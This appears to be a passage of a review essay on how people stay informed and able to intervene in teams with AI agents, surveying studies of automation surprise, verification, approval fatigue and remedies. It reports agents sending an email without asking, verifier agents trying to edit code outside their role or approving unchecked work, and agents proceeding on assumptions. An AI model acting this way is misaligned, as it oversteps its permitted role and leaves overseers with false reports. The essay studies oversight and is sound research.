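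Designers stepped in when something went wrong, but also for other reasons. They acted because of poor work by the agent in 15% of turns and because of a misunderstanding in 11%. They also acted because they wanted to see or use a result sooner (15%), were ready to refine details (10%), or had a new idea from watching the agent's work (4%). These designers were often still deciding what they wanted, whereas an operator who takes over a failed machine is trying to restore normal performance.

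The study was small, and the designers had set aside time to work with the agent, which the engineer has not done. Designers usually worked alongside Cleo when they had nothing else to do, so she would probably leave the agents alone most of the time. Some designers also noticed a problem but did not correct it because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden. A busy peer may therefore not edit an agent's work even if she can do so at any time.

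### Automation surprise

An agent can surprise even people who are paying attention. Sarter and Woods described similar cases of "automation surprise" in aviation, in which cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected and confused its operators.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied twenty computer science students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five everyday tasks and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5.

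One task was to plan a two-day schedule. The agent produced a useful plan but also saved it as a file without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students wrote that the file had surprised them. This is close to automation surprise in a cockpit, because the students had not known that saving a file was part of the job, even though it was harmless and arguably helpful.

In another task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a draft. All 20 students objected. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. They rated their trust at 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. At least one student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a final check.

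Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and distinguish it from automation surprise. The students understood what the agent had done, and most thought the email was adequate or good, but they wished the agent had asked first. The ratings do not completely separate this wish from dissatisfaction with the email, because the email also had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70.

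The students were much less concerned when the agent checked which version of an assignment they should submit, even though a mistake could have affected their grade. High stakes alone therefore do not explain their reaction to the email. The agent only gave advice in the assignment task, and the student could check it before submitting. The email was the only output that reached another person and could not be taken back. The study cannot show which of these features mattered more, because every task had both or neither.

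The students could also discover the agent's unexpected actions within minutes, because they had started each task themselves and were sitting in front of the agent. People in a shared workspace often lack this advantage. The engineer, for example, did not ask for the change to the catalogue and had no reason to look for one.

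## Experiments with mixed teams of people and agents

Research on operators led to four predictions about the engineer. She will know less about the agents' work than about her own, recover worse if the agents cover more stages, check less as they seem more reliable, and miss requests when the agents need more attention than she can spare. To test these predictions, researchers have to put people into teams with agents and see what happens when something goes wrong. Several groups have now set up such teams, but hardly any have also studied what happens when something goes wrong in them.

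### What a clean test needs

A clean test would need four things:

1. People who work inside a team of agents, with a job of their own that depends on the agents' output.
2. Different degrees of automation, assigned at random, with the same task and the same agents.
3. An agent failure that the researchers plant, so that they know what there was to notice and when.
4. Measures of awareness before the failure and of recovery after it.

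Suppose the online shop recruits volunteers to write its payments module for an afternoon while agents do the rest. In one group, the second coder proposes changes to the catalogue and the volunteer chooses between them. In the other, the second coder makes the changes itself. Halfway through, the researchers pause the work and ask the volunteers equally hard questions about payments and the catalogue. Later, the second coder changes the price format and then stalls. The researchers time how long each volunteer takes to notice the new format and to finish the catalogue by hand.

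A planted failure can surprise each volunteer only once, so nobody can take part in both groups. The test would therefore need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That is more people than most of the experiments below had in total.

Software for such a test already exists. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform that can put any number of people and agents in one live session, where the agents can chat, edit shared documents and take other actions that researchers define in advance.

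### Verifying the work of two agents

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a set of software and data-analysis tasks for teams with three fixed roles. The planner reads the full requirements but cannot touch the code. The executor writes and runs the code but sees only a short brief, so the planner must pass on the details. The verifier reads the requirements, inspects the executor's code and logs without being able to change them, and passes or fails the work.

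File permissions enforce these limits. In runs with only agents, the researchers also tried replacing the permissions with written instructions. Teams passed about as many tasks, but verifiers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often. An experiment with people needs enforced limits, because otherwise an agent may do the person's job without anyone noticing.

In the human part of the study, 18 people completed 40 sessions. Some worked alone with access to everything, some formed three-person teams, and some acted as the verifier for an agent planner and an agent executor. The researchers later ran the finished work through an automatic grader.

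| | One person alone | One person with two agents | Three people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Certified as a pass | Not recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Passed every check | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Median share of checks passed | 90% | 86% | 83% |

People who verified agents' work nearly always approved it, usually within a few minutes. But the three-person teams approved everything, so approving faulty work was not limited to people who worked with agents. Members of those teams seemed unaware of the problem. In their 32 survey responses, they blamed time pressure in 17 and information that had not reached the right role in 14, but mentioned missed verification in only 4.

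The pass counts make the approvals look worse than they were. The regrading could not fully recreate the software environment that one test needed, so some of the failed work might have passed in the original environment. Most submissions also met the large majority of the checks.

Kim and colleagues had found a similar weakness in agents. In runs with no people, the verifiers approved 49% of the work that the grader rejected, with rates ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, both small models that newer ones have since overtaken. The overall rate falls to 22% if runs without a verdict count as refusals. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Developers who supervise coding agents take much the same shortcuts.

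The people approved at least 12 of the 13 submissions that failed regrading. That looks far worse than 49%, but their tasks were different, and an unknown number of the 13 may have been sound. The safer conclusion is that using a person as the verifier does not guarantee a better check.

The difference in time is also hard to interpret. Someone working alone has to do the whole task, whereas a verifier receives finished work and cannot edit it, so a verifier should need less time and fewer actions. The 39 actions in a three-person team come to about 13 per person if shared equally. It would be fairer to compare people who verified agents' work with people who verified other people's work on the same tasks.

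People in this study chose their own tasks and whether to work alone or with others, so the tasks were not matched. People who worked with agents completed five of the researchers' 20 target tasks, and nobody did any of those five alone or in a human team. Ten people produced all 17 sessions with agents, so a few hasty people could have had a large effect on the results.

The interface is another possible explanation. The verifier's session ended with a form for recording a verdict, and approving was probably the fastest way to finish. People might check more carefully in a job where they would face consequences for a bad approval.

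To exclude unsuitable sessions from comparisons of outcomes, Kim and colleagues required sessions with agents to last at least five minutes. This rule would remove most of the evidence, because nine of the 17 sessions took less than three minutes. The rule is sensible if those people were not taking the task seriously, but it discards the main finding if people tend to rush when capable agents have done the work. In nine of the 17 responses, people rated how often they had overridden the grader as at least 3 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Some approvals may therefore have been deliberate disagreements with the grader rather than failures to look.

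This study is a limited test of the predictions about a peer. It included real people and more than one agent, but the people's only job was to give approval. Nobody measured how well they understood what the agents had done, and they could not take over the work if they found a fault.

### Visible and silent failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent set up to produce faulty code some of the time. Some faults made the automatic checks fail. Others were silent, meaning the code looked plausible and passed the checks.

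People readily noticed that something was wrong when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some made only generic checks, some never ran anything that could have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. This misreading resembles the loss of comprehension in the car navigation experiment, but it may have a different cause, because the study did not compare these people with people who had written the code themselves.

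Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had not checked its work properly. One said they checked at first but became "mindless" once the system was doing a good job. Another said an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it". These are only recollections, but they fit the experiment, in which a visible failure prompted people to look more closely.

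The shop's price error is a silent failure, so nothing would have prompted the engineer to break from her routine. She would also have had less reason to look than these participants, who were reviewing code they had asked for. However, the experiment had only one agent and did not vary the agent's share of the work.

### Writing together

People can end up writing less when an AI agent does part of the writing. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either a human partner or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could see the shared workspace, chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but unlike a human partner, it could not submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person.

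People who worked with an agent produced 50% more ads per person than people who worked in pairs, though a pair still made about a third more ads in total than one person and an agent. Independent raters preferred the text from teams with an agent and the images from human pairs. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

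People with an agent made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. They also delegated 17% more of the writing, measured by how many of the characters the partner wrote. If understanding comes from doing the work, they should have understood their ads less well. But they also sent 62% more messages, many of them suggestions and instructions, so they were not passive. A short test afterwards on what the ads said and why would have helped show how well they understood them.

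Fewer edits do not necessarily mean less checking, since a person can read a headline carefully and decide it needs no changes. The experiment had no planted errors, so it did not measure how many people would have caught one. It also had no group of people working alone, so it compared two kinds of partner rather than more and less automation.

In Lee, Choi and colleagues' (2026) *DocuTeam*, the person kept more of the writing. Twenty participants each improved two partly written event plans. With one system, several agents watched the document and started discussions beside the relevant passages, while with the other, participants had to start and direct discussions in a side panel. With both systems, participants decided which ideas to put into the plan.

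| Measure | Agents start discussions | Participant starts them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages to steer the agents | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Words added or changed | 449 | 323 |
| Ideas applied from discussions | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| Specificity of the plan, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.28 |
| Workload, out of 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 |
| Confidence in the plan, out of 7 | 4.35 | 4.40 |

Two raters, who did not know which system had produced each plan, also judged the plans from the first system more novel and more relevant. The differences in workload and confidence were not statistically significant. Some participants found the extra discussions overwhelming, while others said they could stop directing the agents and concentrate on the document.

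People therefore do not necessarily do less work when agents take more initiative. They edited less with Ju and Aral's agent, which could write the ads, but more with Lee and colleagues' agents, which mostly raised points for the person to act on. The tasks and comparisons were different, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that people stay involved when they still choose and carry out the actions.

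All but two participants barely read the summaries of the agents' discussions. They preferred to follow the discussions directly, which was manageable in a short session with a single document. The engineer could not follow every conversation among four agents over several weeks, and she might ignore the summaries too.

Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI as Colleagues*, studied 20 people who brainstormed with either several agent "colleagues" or one. People rated their results as better and more novel when they worked with several agents. These ratings need some caution, because participants in Lee and colleagues' study were no more confident in the plans that outside raters preferred.

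### Adding members to a team

Teams of people and agents can perform worse than one agent alone. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this with 38 questions about archaeological data. It tested 13 arrangements of one agent and up to two collaborators, with three runs of each per question, for a total of 1,482 sessions. A language model simulated the human collaborators, with instructions to act as a data analyst or a researcher.

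The researchers tested two ways of organising the teams. In one, the members began by writing a shared memory of who knew what, who would do what, and what evidence the answer needed. In the other, certain actions had to pass an approval gate, so they took effect only after a particular member agreed. Teams with both used the memory to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. The scores run from 0 to 1.

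| Team | Neither | Shared memory | Approval gates | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both collaborators | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Without added structure, the three-member team scored lowest, even though its members exchanged more messages than the smaller teams. The researchers asked a two-member team when copper first peaked in the records. The data analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to act on the request, and it answered the 9th century BCE when the correct answer was the 35th. In a team with both kinds of structure, the analyst's check came before the answer.

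The clearest improvement was in the three-member team, from 0.63 to 0.76. Most of the other differences, including the gap between the best team and the agent alone, are small compared with their standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. The structure therefore clearly improved a poorly performing team, but it may not have produced a team that outperformed the agent alone. It also tripled the number of messages, from about 6 to 18 per session, which would be a bigger problem for a busy engineer than for a language model.

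This experiment provides no evidence about how real people behave. The simulated humans had no other work and no history of harmless messages that might have led them to stop reading. They could also see only their own past actions, while the agent could see everybody's, which may have caused some of the poor coordination. Kotalwar and colleagues regard simulation as a way to find ideas worth testing on people, and the results are most useful for that.

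*HAS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to varying the degree of automation, because it gives a simulated user more or less say over an agent's work. The paper examines 13 tasks that succeeded at one level of human involvement but failed at a higher one, looking for cases where the user stepped in too early or gave redundant or distracting input. Intervening can therefore make the outcome worse, so a good measure of recovery would have to detect that harm, not only time how quickly a person takes over.

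Adding one agent to a group of real people has sometimes helped. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast 34 games. In half the trials, a group also had an agent that followed the discussion, searched the web and posted relevant facts without being asked.

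Groups picked the winner 76% of the time with the agent, compared with 60% without it, and their average error fell by 25%. The agent made no significant difference when they forecast total runs. The difference between these two results was not quite significant (p = .059), so the agent's benefit may not have been limited to one kind of forecast. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which has a commercial interest in agents like this one.

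People sent the same number of messages per minute with or without the agent, so its presence did not make them withdraw. That is encouraging, but the agent mainly collected information, the earliest stage of automation, and left the forecast to the group. The experiment does not show what would happen if an agent made the forecast or posted a false statistic.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) varied the number of agents in a game about choosing a road. The 240 human participants played 40 rounds in rooms of 20 players, where agents held 5, 10 or 15 of the seats. People and agents reacted differently to the same warning, so someone who predicts an agent's behaviour by imagining their own may be wrong. But the players had no shared work, so the game cannot show whether a person loses track of a team when agents outnumber people.

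### A scientist in a team of agents

Most of these experiments lasted no more than two hours, so they can't show what happens when someone falls weeks behind on a colleague's work. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, describe a longer collaboration. One scientist worked with a team of Claude Code agents for more than 50 hours, over three sessions at a laboratory that produces intense X-rays. The agents controlled the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure next and wrote reports. The scientist set the objectives, changed them as results came in, and could talk to any of the agents directly.

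The researchers kept every message and used a language model to trace who had contributed to each decision, with checks by people and two OpenAI models. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. However, many of the participants were agents, and these figures do not measure what the scientist understood.

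The method may be more useful for a clean test than the percentages. For each correction, the researchers looked for the original mistake, the message in which somebody first caught it, and the message that reported the fix. Timestamps for all three would give the time to detection and the time to recovery, even for errors nobody had planned. Researchers could collect such records from ordinary teams for months.

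In this case there was no basis for comparison, because nobody ran the same experiments with less automation or with a scientist operating the instrument by hand. The scientist was also closer to a supervisor than to a peer, because the agents were carrying out the scientist's objectives.

In the study of Team Agent by Qadri and colleagues, by contrast, the participants belonged to real teams and had jobs of their own, but the researchers did not test what participants knew or how they recovered from the agent's mistakes.

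### How much of each prediction researchers have tested

No study here meets all four requirements of a clean test.

| Study | People with their own work among several agents | Degree of automation varied | Failure planted | Awareness or recovery measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | People only verified | Partly, with unmatched tasks | No | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | One agent | No | Yes | Detection and repair of defects |
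| Kotalwar and colleagues | Simulated people | No | No | No |
| Ju and Aral | One agent | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, on one document | Only who started discussions | No | No |
| Schumann and colleagues | One agent in a group of people | Agent present or absent | No | No |
| Luthra and colleagues | One scientist, mainly supervising | No | No | Corrections traced |

The prediction about awareness has some indirect support. People who missed silent defects were often confident, unaware of how little they knew about the code. In the older drone experiments, crews with a software pilot were worse than crews with an expert pilot at getting information to the person who needed it. But none of these experiments compared how well people on a team with agents answered equally hard questions about their own work and the agents' work. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether people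 understood the agents' part unusually badly or just found the whole task difficult.

Nobody tested the prediction about recovery. A test would require different groups to hand over different stages of the work to an agent, and then have each person finish the work after the agent is stopped. Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether people repaired the defects they found, but all the participants had handed over the same kind of work. For now, the only basis for the prediction is the disputed research on operators.

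The evidence on checking is better. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues both show people approving work after too little checking, but they don't test the prediction that people check less as agents seem more reliable. To test that, researchers would have to give some people more error-prone agents than others get, then record how often each person opens the agents' work. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that people do relax after repeated successes, but checking less after fifty good results may be a sensible use of time.

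None of these experiments counted the requests people missed because too many agents needed their attention. The closest evidence comes from the ParallelPilot study by Long and colleagues, but it relied on developers' own ratings of what they noticed, and those developers were supervising the agents full time.

This last prediction also assumes that agents ask for help when they need it. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position: AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, using a GPT-5 mini agent on ten research tasks. They gave the agent a way to question the user and encouraged it to seek feedback, but it asked only one question. When an important resource was unavailable, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. It asked many questions (92) only when instructed to ask before every action.

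The agent's score fell from 0.36 to 0.24 when it asked all those questions, but this does not show that consulting people does harm, because no person answered. The software replied to each question with an automatic prompt to continue, so the agent was interrupted without getting any advice. GPT-5 mini is also an old, small model, and a newer one may be better at recognising when it needs help.

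If the shop's agents behave like this one, they will send the engineer few requests, so she will miss few of them. But she will have to live with decisions they made without asking her, such as the new price format. Counting only unanswered messages would make her morning look like a success, so a test would also have to count the questions that the agents should have asked.

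## Ways to keep people able to contribute and intervene

The online shop has to organise the engineer's work without waiting for a clean experiment. Researchers have proposed many remedies, first for operators and now for people who oversee AI agents. Each addresses a particular cause of poor performance and has its own drawbacks. For example, practice might restore an engineer's rusty skill, but the engineer would still need to be told that the price format changed this morning.

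### Handing work back at intervals

An intermediate level of automation gives the person a permanent share of the work, which should keep them from becoming passive. Adaptive automation varies the person's share over time. Typically, the machine takes over part of a job when the person is overloaded and returns it when they have attention to spare.

*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) varied both the level of automation and how much of the time it was on. People did a control task by hand, except when automation took over for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and they also had a second task that involved monitoring. Low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave better situation awareness, but not better performance or a lower workload. People did better on the monitoring task when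 the automation was on for longer.

These results suggest that the best design depends on the goal. A shop that wanted the engineer to understand the catalogue would choose a different level of automation from one that wanted as much work as possible done that day. The combined effect of level and schedule also differed from the sum of their separate benefits, so designers would have to test the combination they planned to use.

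*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), published by NASA, examines which stages of work suit this kind of switching. Forty students used a simulated radar screen to clear aircraft to land while also keeping a gauge within its limits. Most of the screen was hidden, so they moved a small window around to find each aircraft, then clicked once to contact it and again to clear it.

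One group of eight students worked by hand throughout. Each of the other four groups had help with one stage: the computer moved the window, listed each aircraft's course and collision risk, ranked the aircraft by urgency, or issued the clearance after the first click. The help turned on when a student's performance on the gauge fell well below their training average, and turned off when it rose well above it. Nobody warned the students about these switches.

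Students coped best when the computer helped them carry out actions. By the second trial, that group did better than the fully manual group even during the minutes when the help was off. On the gauge task, students did better with automated searching or clearing than with automated analysis. The list of aircraft from the analysis seems to have given them more to think about, adding to the workload it was supposed to reduce. This also disrupted the switching rule, which relied on students doing better on the gauge once the help came on.

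The evidence for favouring some stages over others is not strong. While the help was on, the advantage of automated clearing was only marginally significant (p < .1). The groups with help for analysis or decisions also had six aircraft on screen at a time instead of five. No group had constant help, so the experiment can't show that switching help on and off is better. Parasuraman and two colleagues (2009) did make that comparison, with people who supervised several uncrewed vehicles. Adaptive automation led to better detection of changes and a lower workload than constant automation.

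People seem to learn most about a system by choosing its actions, which makes decisions worth handing back to the engineer. But switching worked less well for analysis and decisions than for the other stages. If the shop wants her to make some of the catalogue's decisions, it should probably give her planned blocks of time for them. Handing them back unannounced whenever she looked idle would recreate the out-of-the-loop problem.

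### Practice by hand

Practice addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes, which develops over years. The best evidence comes from pilots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a simulator study in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. In another study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. The researchers did not assign pilots different amounts of practice, so other differences between the pilots may explain part of this result.

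Some regulators already require practice. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying but did not require it. This softer approach was less successful. Government auditors reported three years later that the agency lacked a good way to find out how often pilots flew manually.

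The most discussed evidence of skill loss among AI users comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the AI was introduced, the doctors' adenoma detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This would be a serious loss of skill if the AI caused it, but that is uncertain. Only 19 doctors took part, and the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do much of the looking. Adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths would probably have fallen if the doctors had become less skilled, but neither fell significantly.

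Experiments with AI assistance have mostly measured effects within hours. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant for the first 12. With the assistant, they solved more problems than the control group and gave up on fewer. After it was removed, they solved 57%, a lower rate than the control group's, and skipped more. The AI could answer the easy screening questions for participants, so weaker participants may have stayed in the AI group. The researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

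*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap among people solving logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not asked. But people chose whether to ask, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to. Those who asked were also faster with the AI than they later were alone, so managers who judge skill by output may overestimate what people can do without AI.

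Other results depend on how people use the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice but lowered their later unaided scores. A tutor that guided students largely prevented this. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, access to AI reduced programmers' mastery of a code library that was new to them. A 2024 study by Karny and colleagues found no later loss of skill. None of these experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill.

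The experiment with programmers is the most relevant to the engineer, because she is less likely to forget how to program than to never learn the catalogue's code. Requiring her to practise programming would not help with that unless she practised on the catalogue, which would take time away from her own module.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts are meant to let a person stop an agent before it takes a harmful action. But people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

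Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more informative test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt during a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

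The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they might be more careful with their own code. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case fatigue would explain less of the drop. Even so, 17% is a poor rate for people who were not yet tired.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe similar habits among users of Codex, the company's coding agent, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). A sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

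Both companies now let users have an AI system review the actions instead. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

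That is far better than 13.6%, but Anthropic was testing its own product and doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. These reviewers also look for particular kinds of harm, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. The second coder's change from 1999 to 19.99 was an ordinary edit to a file it was allowed to edit, so an automatic reviewer would probably have let it through.

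People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a danger, but they are still taking part in the decision. Claude Code's agent teams approve their members' plans automatically, which removes the kind of request that people are most likely to engage with.

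Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. Another possible explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

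People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The engineer could have made this kind of contribution to the price change. Claude itself stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Neither interruptions nor questions help when the person isn't watching and the agent doesn't detect that it is missing information.

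### When the automatic checker fails

If an AI system checks the agents' work, people get less practice at checking. Gan and Gan ask how much verification capacity an organisation should preserve for when the checker stops working. They define verification capacity as a person's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automatic checker.

In the model, human skill fades without practice or training, and both cost money. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so a sensible organisation pays for less practice and training. The table gives simulated results for three organisations after a long period without a failure.

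| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

This resembles the routine-failure trade-off but has a different cause. In the model, the employer has decided, fully aware of the risk, that practice is not worth its cost; the people are not complacent or out of date. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the worst (8.8% compared with 15.0%).

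The numbers follow from assumptions about how fast skill fades and what training costs, so they are not estimates for any real company. The model also assumes that people and the checker can largely substitute for each other. A checker that needs an expert to interpret its output could make human skill more valuable.

An organisation that cannot accept 21.5% could set a minimum share of errors that people would always catch. In the simulation, setting this minimum at half would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. Hiring or training people after a failure would help too late to replace this minimum. For example, if people lose 10% of their capacity each month and new training first helps four months after a failure, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the minimum capacity to avoid falling below it before the training helps.

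During a failure, people can also catch more errors by being more suspicious. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, but it would spend more time on work that had nothing wrong with it.

Because suspicion alone can raise the catch rate, Gan and Gan measure ability with a standard index from signal detection theory:

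d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the shop gives a reviewer 100 faulty changes and 100 sound ones, without the checker. She catches 50 faults and wrongly flags 5 sound changes, so her d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.65. A colleague catches 80 faults but flags 30 sound changes, so his d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. The colleague catches more faults but is no better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. The standard error for a test of this size is about 0.25, so the shop would need more cases to tell which reviewer is better.

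A test like this would show whether the engineer could recognise a faulty catalogue change if she looked at one, but not whether she would look. The model excludes situation awareness by design and covers only failures that somebody has noticed, whereas the price error went unnoticed while every tool was working.

### Designing for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose a much wider set of remedies. They argue that developers of AI agents should treat an overseer's attention and skill as seriously as the agent's abilities, and that companies that use agents should change how they organise work. Their proposals fall into six groups.

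| Group | An example | What it is meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | People record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Anchoring on the agent's answer |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together | Fatigue from many small approvals |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Lapses in attention that nobody notices |
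| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | People take breaks, rotate tasks or share long shifts | Tiredness |
| Role design | The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval | A motive to approve bad work |

This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test the proposals. Some have support from research in other settings. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI system's advice can reduce their reliance on it when it is wrong. Other proposals are new, such as tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Nobody has shown that the proposals together keep people effective over months of work with agents.

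The proposals also have drawbacks, and the paper acknowledges several of them. Users may dislike designs that make them think harder. Behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results to judge people's performance. People might then learn to look diligent, for instance by leaving each request open for a minute before approving it.

Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. The paper argues that if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for smooth summaries that discourage checking, and people would then check even less. Each step is plausible, but the paper does not show the full cycle in a working product.

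Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as they adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This objection deserves more weight than they give it, because there is still little evidence of lasting skill loss. But it fits the evidence on approval prompts less well, because experienced users have adapted partly by turning the prompts off.

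Some argue that better explanations and logs, a second proposed solution, would solve only part of the problem. A tired person won't read a better log carefully, and an explanation can itself persuade people to accept a wrong answer. No interface can give a reviewer more time or a reason to refuse. Consistent with this, some ParallelPilot users reported that they could see more of their agents' work but felt they understood less.

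The third view is that people will not need to oversee agents once developers have trained the agents to follow human preferences well. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the progress this requires, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. The shop's price error suggests another objection, because it came from a missing fact rather than a bad motive. A better-behaved agent might have checked who used the old format, but somebody would still have had to tell it or record the answer where it could find it.

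### Which remedies suit a peer

Most of these remedies assume that the person's job is to oversee the machine. If the engineer had to approve every command, take scheduled breaks from monitoring and pass regular tests on all four agents' work, overseeing the agents would become her main job and the payments module would come second. Four simpler changes fit her position better, although nobody has tested them on people who work as peers of AI agents.

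She already owns the payments module, and the shop could also give her ownership of the format in which the catalogue supplies prices. She would then have to take part in the kind of catalogue decision most likely to break her code, but could ignore others, such as the choice of product photographs. The second coder would sometimes have to wait for her, which matters little if the format changes twice a month. If it changes every hour, the two modules probably need a different boundary.

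Rotation would give her broader knowledge. Half a day on the catalogue every two weeks would take 5% of her working time. She should choose and write a change herself, since the experiments on steering and watching suggest that people are better prepared to monitor a job if they have done it than if they have only watched it. Rotation is less useful for the agents, which would not remember their work on payments unless someone wrote it down.

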